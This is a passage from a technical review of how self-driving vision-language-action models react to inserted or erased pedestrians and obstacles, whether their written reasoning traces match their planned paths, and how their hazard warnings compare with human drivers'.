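Each Δ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with her erased, and the method measures both plans against her real position. *A* is 1 if the plan avoids hitting her and 0 if not. *C* is the smallest gap in metres, limited to the range 0 to 1. *T* is the time before the plan first comes within a metre of her, as a share of the 2.5 seconds examined. *S* is the average gap in metres, and tanh maps its change to a value between −1 and 1.

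Suppose that under the plan made without the pedestrian, the car comes within a metre of her after 1.5 seconds and then hits her. With her visible, the car comes within a metre after 2 seconds, stops half a metre short of her, and keeps an average gap 0.4 metres larger. The four changes score 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.38, so HS is their average, 0.52. A score of 0 means the plan was no safer with her visible.

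The six models scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The human driver's actual path scored 0.57, although it differs from the models' plans for other reasons too. On a second set of 246 scenes, Yang and colleagues looked for clear cases of avoidance, in which seeing the pedestrian both moved the plan and widened the average gap by at least half a metre. They found 15 among the 787 cases that required a reaction, or 1.9%.

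To get that many cases, the researchers told the models the car was travelling at 4 or 8 metres per second, although it was standing still in most of the recordings. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 also receive earlier frames, which may have been inconsistent with the stated speed. The rate was also 1.9% at the recorded speeds, but that was one case in 53.

Editing the scene to look like night changed every model's plan more than erasing the pedestrian did. Some change would be reasonable, since a careful driver might slow down in the dark, but three models planned to drive faster, one by 37%.

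The pairs also showed why some models rarely hit anyone. DiffusionDrive's plans covered only half the distance that the human drivers did, so they seldom reached the pedestrian whether or not she was visible. At 8 metres per second, the plans hit her in 7.6% of cases when she was visible and 9.2% when she was erased. From the collision rate alone, the model would appear to yield to pedestrians.

A large change to a plan doesn't necessarily make it safer. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to insert 21 kinds of hazard into real scenes, producing 3,181 before-and-after pairs. Of the seven planners tested, Impromptu VLA changed its plans the most, by 2.2 metres on average, but 79% of its new plans entered the hazard area. The figure was at least 78% for each of the other six.

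### ReactBench-AD: putting an object in the car's path

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) built pairs with more control over the added object. They took 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark, and 1,045 from NVIDIA's driving data, with the car moving at 5 to 40 km/h. They rendered a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into each scene, one at a time. They drew the object into up to four camera views and four successive frames, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow.

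The object stands where the front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later in the recording, so a car that drives on as recorded will hit it. The crossing pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and reaches that point at the same moment as the car. At a steady speed *v*, an object *t* seconds ahead is at a distance of *vt*, so the required deceleration is

*a* = *v*² / 2*vt* = *v* / 2*t*

A car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and two seconds from a collision must brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop in time, less than the braking needed for our pedestrian at 30 metres. At half a second, it must brake at 11.1 m/s², which is more than a car can manage. Theodoridis and colleagues counted a collision as unavoidable if braking at 8 m/s² would not prevent it. Such cases occurred only at half a second, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

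They tested four vision-language-action models and two world-action models, which start from a video generator instead of a vision-language model. Each model planned once with the object and once without it, and they scored both plans against the object. A plan is safe if it causes no collision and, on NAVSIM, also stays on the road. The safety gain is the share of safe plans when the model can see the object minus the share when it can't. These are the gains, in percentage points, with the object two seconds ahead:

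| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
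| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, with the standing pedestrian on NVIDIA scenes, but 62% of those plans were still unsafe. Both Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage on NAVSIM, which lacks some of the cameras they expect and has longer gaps between frames. The other four models were trained on NAVSIM, so they didn't have this disadvantage. When they failed to avoid a collision, having the object in view lowered their speed at contact by less than 2 km/h. With a crossing pedestrian in view, 35% of AutoVLA's plans shifted by less than 5 centimetres on average.

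The objects were easy to detect, since an ordinary detector that had no part in the driving found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. This doesn't prove that the driving models detected them too. There is better evidence for the Alpamayo models, because their reasoning traces changed. In the vast majority of scenes with an added pedestrian, the trace mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, yet most of the planned paths still led to a collision.

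The added car seems to have caused a different error. Alpamayo 1.5 described it as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. The most common response in Alpamayo 1.5's traces was to keep a distance from the car, which would be sensible if it were moving.

### Swapping the reasoning traces

Adding a pedestrian to a scene can affect an Alpamayo model's planned path through either the images or the model's written reasoning trace. An ordinary comparison of the scene with and without the pedestrian changes both at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

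To separate the effects of the images and the trace, Theodoridis and colleagues saved the traces from the original and edited scenes, then ran both Alpamayo models on all four combinations of images and trace. In one mixed case, the trace contains a warning about a pedestrian who isn't in the images, while in the other, the images show a pedestrian but the trace was written for an empty road. They used the NVIDIA scenes with the object two seconds ahead.

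Adding the object to the images improved safety more than adding it to the trace alone. Once the object was visible, the trace written for the edited scene led to safer plans than the trace written for the original. Both the images and the trace therefore affect the plan, and the images affect it more. The comparison of traces doesn't show whether the right trace helped or the wrong one did harm, since a trace written for an empty road may include an instruction to keep driving. In the mixed cases, the images and trace also contradict each other, which may have been rare in the models' training data.

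A second experiment kept the edited images but replaced the trace with a fixed sentence. When that sentence was an order to stop immediately, Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans was 7 to 15 percentage points higher than with its own trace, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, no fixed sentence changed the share by more than 2.6 points.

Finally, they hid the whole trace from the path generator in 300 unedited scenes. This moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.89 metres on average and Alpamayo 2's by 0.55 metres, compared with almost 0.7 metres for both models when new random numbers were drawn. An investigator who reads "slow down for the pedestrian" in a log should therefore treat it as one influence on the path, and a fairly weak one for Alpamayo 2.

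### Teaching a model to brake

If a model barely reacts to a pedestrian, it may be unable to recognise that she is in the way, or it may never have learned to brake hard for obstacles. Theodoridis and colleagues tested this by training ReCogDrive further on 11,742 edited scenes with an object in the car's path. For each scene, they calculated a path that braked to a stop a metre short of the object where possible. They added as many edited scenes with the same kinds of objects beside the path, where the right response was to drive on, so that the model couldn't learn to brake whenever an image was edited. They also included an equal number of unedited scenes, which helped preserve the model's ordinary driving.

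The training changed only the part of the model that generates the path, not its vision-language part. After 276 training steps, the average safety gain rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the score for ordinary driving fell from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked for animals, which weren't in this training, and the gain for them rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points.

Theodoridis and colleagues take this to suggest that the vision-language part already encoded whether the road ahead was blocked. That is plausible, given how little training was needed. But the retrained part may have learned to infer whether the road was blocked from more general information about the scene. In that case, the original model had the information needed for a hazard label but did not form the label itself.

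Standard training may even have weakened the reaction. In slower scenes, ReCogDrive's safety gain for a stationary car fell from 10.4 points after the first stage of training to 4.9 and then 3.3, while its benchmark score rose from 84.1 to 90.8. Emergencies are rare in the data behind that score, so a model can improve on it without learning to brake for them. (The first two stages also used different path generators, which may explain part of the first drop.)

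### Editing traces and leftover evidence

All of these results assume that the two scenes differ only in the object. As in a deletion test, though, the model may react to the edit itself. In *SparseWAM* (2026), two people inspected every edited image because an image editor can fail without warning. Yang and colleagues pasted inpainted patches onto empty road and found that these moved the plans 5% to 17% as far as erasing a pedestrian did.

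Added objects raise the opposite worry, that a model ignores them because they look fake. Theodoridis and colleagues checked this with 308 real scenes in which a real vehicle stood 5 to 15 metres ahead. They changed the recorded speed but not the images, so that the car seemed to be driving towards the vehicle. When the vehicle was 1.5 seconds away, braking at 3 m/s² or less would have avoided a collision, but at most 1% of the plans from ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM were safe. Poor rendering therefore can't fully explain why these three models fail to respond to added objects. The retrained ReCogDrive produced safe plans in 54% of these tests, up from 7%, so it hadn't merely learned to spot rendered objects. The check doesn't cover AutoVLA or the Alpamayo models, because the earlier frames they use would reveal the true speed.

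Removing an object can also leave evidence of it behind, such as a pedestrian's shadow on the road or the red glow of a car's tail lights on wet tarmac. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, had five people rate three removal tools. The one that also removed shadows and reflections scored 4.61 out of 5, and the others scored 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers still discarded any scene in which something revealed the removed object.

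The car's own motion is harder to erase than the object. If the driver had begun to slow down for a pedestrian, the speed record still shows the slowing after she is removed from the video. Similarly, *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) reports that some cleanly edited videos still showed the camera car swerving around nothing. When a pedestrian is added instead, the speed record shows no reaction to her, even though she is in plain view. A model that relies heavily on this record may treat the lack of reaction as a reason to carry on.

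### One plan or a whole drive

Yang et al. and Theodoridis et al. used open-loop testing, which scores a single plan made from a frozen moment. A real car replans many times as it approaches an object, so a weak first reaction might grow into a proper stop.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and let the model replan as it approached. Frontal collisions occurred in about one in four runs without the vehicle and about four in five with it. At the moments they examined, gentle braking of no more than 1.4 m/s² would still have been enough to avoid a collision.

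A stricter version of the test added nothing to the scene. A car already driving ahead either continued or stopped. In 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the stopped car in 13. The car ahead clearly affected the plan, but too little. These simulated drives don't show how often a car on the road would fail this way.

### An effect does not show the route

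If adding the pedestrian barely changes the plan, the model may not have detected her, its path generator may be unable to produce a hard stop, or detection and path generation may be poorly connected. Comparing the plans with and without her doesn't show which fault occurred, and an engineer would have to repair a different part for each.

Cercola and colleagues needed further experiments to tell these apart. They trained a simple classifier on Alpamayo 1.5's internal record of the images, and it distinguished blocked roads from empty ones almost perfectly. Yet in every test scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the planned path ran into it. They then used the obstacle's exact position to steer the path generator as it produced a path. The share of paths that ran into an obstacle fell from 58% to 15%, and all the remaining failures were at 8 metres, where some vehicles left no room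 to stop. So the generator could plan to brake, and the model's internal record contained the information it needed, but that information had too little influence on the plan. The car's speed record had far more influence, since removing it changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

Large effects need the same caution. If the car brakes when the pedestrian appears, a second pair of images with a litter bin in her place would help show whether the model responded to a person or to any upright shape. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes adding or removing pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs to find which features inside a planner respond to them. But such a response doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Neither does Cercola and colleagues' classifier, as they acknowledge. To test that, an engineer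 has to change the feature while keeping the images the same, and see whether the plan changes.

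## When a model explains a hazard in words, do the words match what it saw and did?

Cercola and colleagues had to train a classifier to find out whether Alpamayo 1.5's internal record of the images contained an obstacle. A reasoning trace is much easier to use, because anyone can read "slow down for the pedestrian". But a reader will infer both that the model detected a pedestrian and that its planned path slows down because of the pedestrian. Either inference can be false while the other is true, so researchers have to test them separately.

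### How Alpamayo produces a trace and a path

Alpamayo's language model writes the trace one fragment of a word at a time. A separate path generator then starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, each layer of the generator draws on everything the matching layer of the language model has stored, including the images and the car's motion. If the generator ignored the words, it would still have the information it needs to brake for our pedestrian.

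Training doesn't rule this out. The language model learns to reproduce a reference trace, and the path generator learns to reproduce a recorded path. To train the generator, engineers mix the recorded path *a* with random noise *ε*:

*z* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at *t* = 1 it is the recorded path. The generator learns to output *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the path. Its error measures only how well it recovers the recorded path, not whether the words had any effect.

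Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, prove that learning from recorded drives alone gives no advantage to a planner that uses the words. Suppose a planner *P* turns a scene *x* and a decision in words *c* into a path. The recordings contain only one decision for each scene, written *c*(*x*). Now define another planner:

*P*′(*x*, *c*) = *P*(*x*, *c*(*x*))

*P*′ ignores the decision it receives and uses the one recorded with the scene instead. The two planners produce identical paths on the training data and so get the same scores, but *P*′ would brake for the pedestrian even if its text read "accelerate".

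The proof covers only learning from recordings. The training in *Alpamayo-R1* also includes a reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model is rewarded for its answers, partly based on whether the trace agrees with the path. But *P*′ could earn that reward too, as long as its text and path both suited the scene.

### ORION's words and ORION's boxes

Zhang and colleagues tested the perception side with ORION, a driving model with two outputs they could compare. Its perception heads detect objects, and its language head answers questions in words. ORION drove in a simulator, where the true position of every road user is known. An object counted as a hazard if, at constant velocity, it would meet the front of the car within three seconds. Our pedestrian in the lane counts as a hazard, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds.

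The drives produced 26,638 frames. For hazards, Zhang and colleagues left out borderline cases and scored the remaining 8,950:

| | Perception heads correct | Language head correct | Frames where they contradict each other | Contradictions where the language head is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 95.5% | 87.0% | 12.9% | 84% |
| Red light for the car's lane | 95.7% | 95.5% | 7.1% | 51% |

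Hazard contradictions occurred in about 1,150 frames, and the language head was wrong in about 970 of them. These contradictions were more common in complex scenes (14.8%) than in simple ones (3.7%). For red lights, the two heads were equally accurate, and when they disagreed, either was about as likely to be wrong.

So the language head did worse specifically at judging danger, which depends on distance and movement. Part of the gap may come from the test, though. Zhang and colleagues used the three-second rule to turn the perception heads' boxes into a hazard judgement, whereas the language head answered a question directly and may have applied a slightly different idea of danger. Even so, an engineer should trust the boxes over the sentence when they disagree about a hazard.

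Text explanations do better on tests of whether the object they name is present. Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had named in its reasoning trace, then ran the model again. In the scenes they inspected, the new traces from AutoVLA and two Alpamayo models no longer mentioned the object.

### Plausible answers without an image

A harsher test is to remove the whole image. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, put 26,788 yes-or-no questions to six open vision-language models not specially trained for driving. The best answered 78% of the bad-weather questions and 80% of the junction questions correctly. When a blank replaced the image, models often still gave a confident recommendation without noting that there was nothing to see. With the image in place, models justified some wrong answers by citing wet roads or blocked views that weren't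 there. The team selected these explanations from cases where the models had failed, so they don't show how common the fault is.

The scores show further signs of guessing. All six models did better at night than on clear days, although it is easier to see on a clear day. This is probably because "yes" is usually the right answer at night to questions such as whether to turn on the headlights. Five of the six scored between 37% and 52% on negated versions of the weather questions, no better than chance. When Gangisetty and colleagues changed clear scenes to fog, rain or snow, only 13% to 39% of the answers changed. That result is harder to interpret, because fog shouldn't change the answer to every question.

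*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) reports that SmolVLM, a small model, kept the same driving action in 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but changed it in 90% of frames when there was no image. Its action evidently depended on having an image, but hardly on what the image showed. Other models depended much more on the content. Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept its action in 40% of frames with a blank image, and MiniCPM-V-4.5 in none.

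Planned paths can also change little when the camera image is removed. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the image from Impromptu VLA, which also receives the car's speed and its motion over the past three seconds. The model's average path error, measured against recorded drives, rose only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In a simulator that stages dangerous encounters, its safety score fell by 14.6%, but the score had little room to fall because the model already collided in 77% of cases with the camera working. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% did more harm than removing the image, cutting the safety score by 31.5%.

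Vision-language models do use images, at least on everyday questions. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), seven models fell to nearly chance accuracy on such questions without the image, but most stayed well above chance when the image was heavily masked or noisy. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model saw the details a person would use to justify it.

### When the words and the plan disagree

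The simplest way to check whether a model's words match its actions is to compare the decision in its text with the path it plans at the same moment. Zhang and colleagues did this for MindDrive, which puts its speed decision into words such as "slow down" or "maintain moderate speed". The decision and the path did not match in 83.5% of frames. In five successive frames of one run, the written decision was to hold a steady speed while the planned path had the car speeding up, and the car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of these frames.

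The 83.5% probably overstates the problem. In most of the disagreements, the words were to maintain a speed, but the path had the car accelerating. If "maintain moderate speed" means driving at a moderate speed, though, a slow car has to accelerate to get there.

A low figure can mislead as well. For ORION, Zhang and colleagues compared only whether the text and the path each called for yielding, meaning slowing or stopping. The two disagreed in 23.8% of frames, which sounds much better. To allow for luck, they divided the disagreement by the amount expected from two unrelated outputs that call for yielding just as often:

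normalised gap = observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

ORION's normalised gap was 0.97, and unrelated outputs would have disagreed in about 24.5% of frames, so the words were almost useless for predicting the path.

Changing the words while keeping the images the same gives stronger evidence. When Zhang and colleagues forced MindDrive's speed decision to a chosen value, the path followed it in only 27% to 30% of cases. The paths available for different decisions ended half a metre apart on average, so the choice of words hardly mattered. When they forced a new decision into the commentary of SimLingo, another driving model, its path followed in 32% of cases. But SimLingo had been trained to follow direct instructions and did so in 94% to 100% of cases, so its path generator can respond to words.

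Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning text of four models. Any change of wording can shift a model's path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. In Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. On one dataset, AutoVLA's path moved by an extra 0.45 metres when they deleted the text, but by only an extra 0.01 metres when they inserted a decision from another scene. AutoVLA's path there depended much more on whether text was present than on what it said.

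They also looked at unedited outputs whose text described a move left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the matching side in 187 of 202 cases, and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The test may understate how often Alpamayo's path matches its text, because its traces often describe a small "nudge" within the lane. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it started. Measuring the path against the centre of the lane would settle this.

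### The obstacle is in the record, and the path still runs into it

Cercola and colleagues looked for the obstacle with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in Alpamayo 1.5's record of the images by a learned weight and adds up the results. If such a simple calculation can tell blocked roads from empty ones, the information must be fairly easy to extract. The researchers trained the probe on pairs of simulated scenes with the same street, camera views and car motion. Only one scene in each pair had a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead.

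The probe reached an AUC of 0.998 on streets it had not been trained on, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen blocked scene higher than a randomly chosen empty one 99.8% of the time. Yet the planned paths often entered the obstacle's space. At 8 metres, most of them braked almost to a stop, but too late.

The probe may have succeeded more by detecting objects than by identifying which ones are dangerous. It stopped working when Cercola and colleagues applied it to a different simulator. After retraining, it separated vehicles from empty road more easily than it separated stopped vehicles from moving ones. A planner needs the second distinction to decide whether to brake.

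To measure the influence of each input, the researchers took 120 real driving clips and changed one input at a time. They blanked the cameras, deleted the car's motion history, or swapped in a reasoning trace from another clip. For each version, they averaged six planned paths and measured how far the average path shifted along the road and sideways. Along the road, the motion history had a far larger effect than the cameras, and swapping the reasoning trace had the smallest effect. The cameras mattered much more for steering. In another 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense crowds, the motion history still had about 12 times the effect of the cameras along the road.

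Some of that dominance is reasonable. Without the car's current speed, a model can't predict how far the car will travel in six seconds, and most clips don't require hard braking. A test with a stopped vehicle is more worrying. Cercola and colleagues placed the vehicle 8 metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned paths became 0.41 metres longer on average. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the text, but it shows that a model can call for a stop in almost every trace without planning shorter paths on average.

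They found a similar mismatch between description and decision in Senna, a model that outputs driving decisions in words. Senna often described the stopped vehicle, but it chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not the vehicle was there.

### Five checks on a reasoning trace

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined whether better driving comes with better written reasoning. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed and whether each fitted the scene, and the team checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the trace was unchanged or worse. With 200 samples split into many categories, the result is tentative, but it gives no reason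 to treat a better path as a sign of better reasoning.

Foutter and colleagues then set out what a trustworthy trace would look like. They divide it into a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision, followed by the path. For our pedestrian, their five checks would be:

1. Scene and description: is there really a pedestrian in the lane?
2. Description and justification: does "the car must stop before reaching her" follow from the description?
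3. Justification and decision: is the decision "stop"?
4. Decision and path: does the path come to a stop?
5. Justification and path: does it stop before reaching her? (A path that stops five metres beyond her passes the fourth check and fails this one.)

A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five.

#### Why passing is not proof

Suppose the path generator carries out decisions correctly. If the words determine the path, the decision "stop" always produces a path that stops. If a trace contains "stop" but the path speeds up, something other than the words must have set the path. Foutter and colleagues extend this reasoning to the whole chain, which makes consistency necessary for faithfulness.

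A trace can pass all five checks without influencing how the car drives. For example, a car could have two unconnected programs that both receive the camera images, one to plan the path and the other to write the trace. If both work well, the trace describes the pedestrian, gives a sensible justification and ends in "stop", and the planned path stops in front of her. The trace passes every check, but deleting the program that writes it wouldn't change the car's driving.

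Even the claim that consistency is necessary depends on a strict definition, in which each step follows sensibly from the one before. Suppose a model wrongly detects a pedestrian on an empty road, writes that a pedestrian is there, and brakes because of that text. The trace fails the first check but correctly reports why the car braked, just as CW-Net's "approaching stopped vehicle" could be the real reason for a stop with no vehicle ahead. A consistency filter would discard this trace, even though an investigator would want it.

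The definition also requires the path to depend on the decision alone. No practical car could meet this requirement, because a decision such as "stop, keep to the lane" doesn't specify where the lane goes. It would be more realistic to require that the decision determine the manoeuvre, with the path's geometry taken from the images.

#### Training with a critic

Foutter and colleagues used the checks to train a driving model. They first had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general vision-language model, label each link in a large set of traces as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 traces that four people also labelled, its labels matched the majority's 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on Gemini's labels. It reached 87% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent links. Finally, they trained the driving model with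 two rewards, one for paths close to the human driver's and one for traces that Pinocchio rated as consistent.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the model had not trained, 61.4% of its traces passed every check. The pass rate was 43.4% when training rewarded only the path, and 57.5% when it rewarded traces that a general model judged similar to reference reasoning. The average path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. The comparison favours Pinocchio because Gemini supplied its training labels and graded the final test.

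The researchers also used an image generator to insert fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded appropriately with its path in 32% of the scenes and with its text in 18%. It did both, with the text giving the hazard as the reason, in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but that is about five scenes compared with three.

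### What text is good for

A passenger can understand an explanation in words without training, but needs practice to read a heat map or a list of percentages. Unlike a fixed set of concepts like CW-Net's, text can also name things that no one listed in advance, such as the large bush in the COOOL contest.

Written reasoning can also improve driving. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning *functional* if it leads to better actions, whether or not it is faithful. In ReactBench-AD, plans were safer with a trace that matched the scene. Cercola and colleagues found that traces could also reveal hazards that a separate detector missed. In one test, a detector that used the model's internal record caught 71% of the hazards. Adding warnings from the trace raised that to 87%, but false alarms also rose from 11% to 18%. With a better detector, the trace revealed almost no additional hazards and added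 many false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues show that training can make a model's path depend on its words. Their model, Commit2Drive, chooses between stopping, slowing, keeping its speed and accelerating, and adds a target such as "stop within 16 metres". During training, it learns a different path for every decision that would be safe and legal in a scene, including those the human driver didn't take. A planner like *P*′ fails at this because it gives the same path for every decision. Commit2Drive's decision and planned path disagreed in 1.8% of frames, and when a decision was forced on the model, the path followed it at least 99% of the time. Without the alternative paths in training, the disagreement rose to 25%, and the model drove slightly worse.

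This makes "stop" a faithful account of the plan, at least at that moment. But the car replans constantly, and its actual motion over the next few seconds differed from the decision in 52% of frames. A faithful account of the plan also doesn't establish that the pedestrian was the reason for choosing "stop". Commit2Drive writes its facts about the scene from its own detections, using fixed templates, so they can't contradict its boxes. But the part of the model that makes the decision receives the images as well as those facts, so someone would still have to remove the pedestrian from both and see whether the decision changes.

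Speed has been another obstacle to using text in a car. In Cercola and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.3 seconds to produce a plan. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 32 metres and has already reached our pedestrian. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, which takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on the company's in-car computer. It saves time partly by writing a trace only when the situation seems to need one, so a missing trace can't show that the model detected no hazard.

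NVIDIA also released AlpaJudge, a model that scores the quality of traces, and uses its scores both to choose training examples and as rewards. That should produce traces that people find more accurate and sensible. To find out whether the car also acts on the traces, an engineer has to change the words and run the path generator again.

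## Do models and human drivers flag the same hazards, at the same moment, for the same reasons?

A safety driver checks a warning against the road in front of her, because she has no time to edit a reasoning trace and rerun the path generator. She will stop trusting a system that warns her when she sees no hazard or warns too late. Human judgement is therefore the usual standard for hazard labels, although drivers also miss hazards and disagree about when a situation becomes dangerous. Psychologists have studied these differences for decades, and their methods help compare people with models.

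### Why experienced drivers respond sooner

In the standard hazard perception test, people watch traffic filmed from the driver's seat and press a button as soon as they notice a hazard. In another version, the screen goes black and they predict what happens next. *Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety*, from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, describes both versions as valid. It also reports that drivers who need several attempts to pass are more likely to crash than those who pass the first time.

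Experienced drivers respond to hazards much faster than novices. *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* tested both groups inside a brain scanner. Novices took 3.58 seconds on average to respond, and experienced drivers took 1.32. In the extra 2.26 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 31 metres, about the distance to our pedestrian.

The delay doesn't necessarily mean that novices see the hazard later. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response*, many studies found that novices looked at the hazard about as soon as experienced drivers did, but other studies found that novices then took longer to respond. Novices may be worse at telling dangerous situations from harmless ones, or they may press the button only at a higher level of danger.

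Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. If *H* is the share of hazardous clips on which a viewer warns and *F* is the share of harmless clips on which she warns, then

sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity measures how well the viewer tells the two kinds of clip apart. The criterion is her threshold, and a higher value means that she needs more evidence before she warns. Here are three invented viewers:

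| Viewer | Warns on hazardous clips | Warns on harmless clips | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Carla | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

Ben misses half of the hazards, but he tells hazardous clips from safe ones as well as Anna does. He could match her results by speaking up sooner. If Carla spoke up sooner, she would catch more hazards but also raise many more false alarms.

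Research on real drivers supports both explanations. *Effects of Driving Experience and Hazard Types on Hazard Detection* attributes slow responses to strict criteria rather than low sensitivity, so slow drivers would resemble Ben. But *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?*, a study of 143 people, found that learners, novices and experienced drivers also differed in sensitivity. The two results don't contradict each other, because the second study used a multiple-choice prediction test instead of a button press.

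### Showing people and models the same frames

Vasileva compared six general multimodal models with people on the same video. Of the 925 real clips, 490 were dashcam accidents from the DADA collection, 176 were hazard clips from a second collection that includes everyday accidents as well as driving, and 259 had no hazard. For each decision, a model received 31 frames covering the previous five seconds. It had to output a decision on whether to warn now and a risk rating from 0 (none) to 4 (critical). Three people answered the same questions about 820 of these five-second windows, taken from 180 clips.

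The raters could pause and replay a window, and they had often seen earlier windows from the same clip, whereas the models started afresh with each window. The raters also had no car to control. Their answers therefore show what attentive viewers can find in the frames, and someone driving might do worse.

Annotators had already marked the onset of each hazard. In the DADA clips, the accident typically followed 1.7 seconds later. To measure how well a viewer noticed the change, Vasileva compared the viewer's risk rating half a second after the onset with their rating one second before it. A clip scores 1 if the rating rose, 0.5 if it stayed the same and 0 if it fell, and the onset score is the average over all clips. Because the score compares each viewer only with themselves, it mostly reflects sensitivity to the change, though a viewer who gives every moment the same rating scores 0.5,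 the same as guessing.

The three raters scored 0.76, 0.68 and 0.77, an average of 0.73. The models trailed that average by 0.06 to 0.18:

| Model | Onset score | Median first warning before the accident | Hazard clips with no warning before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 2.1 seconds | 15% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.67 | 2.0 seconds | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 3.4 seconds | 3% |
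| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.59 | 2.3 seconds | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.56 | 3.5 seconds | 7% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.56 | 2.3 seconds | 52% |

The onset scores cover the 150 hazard clips that people also rated, and the other columns cover all 666 hazard clips. The median excludes clips where the model never warned. The two best models did about as well as the weakest of the three raters.

#### Too early or too late

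One second before the onset, people warned on 25% of the clips, while Claude Opus 5.5 warned on 57% and GLM-5.3-Flash on 47%. Half a second before the accident, people warned on 84%, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro warned on only 59% and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL on 19%.

An early warning is very useful if it flags the right hazard. At 50 km/h, a warning 3.4 seconds before the car reaches a stationary obstacle leaves 47 metres, and the car can stop with gentle braking of 2.0 m/s². A warning 2.1 seconds ahead leaves 29 metres and requires 3.3 m/s². With half a second left, the car would need 13.9 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver. These figures ignore the time a large model takes to respond.

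A more cautious threshold doesn't fully explain how Claude Opus 5.5 differs from the human raters. Between one second before the onset and half a second after it, people's average risk rating rose by 0.86 levels, and the average ratings of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon rose by 0.78. The ratings of the other four models, including Opus, rose by only 0.17 to 0.33 levels. Raising Opus's threshold would remove many early warnings, but also many timely ones.

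#### People disagree too

Any two raters gave the same answer about whether to warn on 81.9% of the windows. Some of that agreement is luck, so Vasileva also calculated kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

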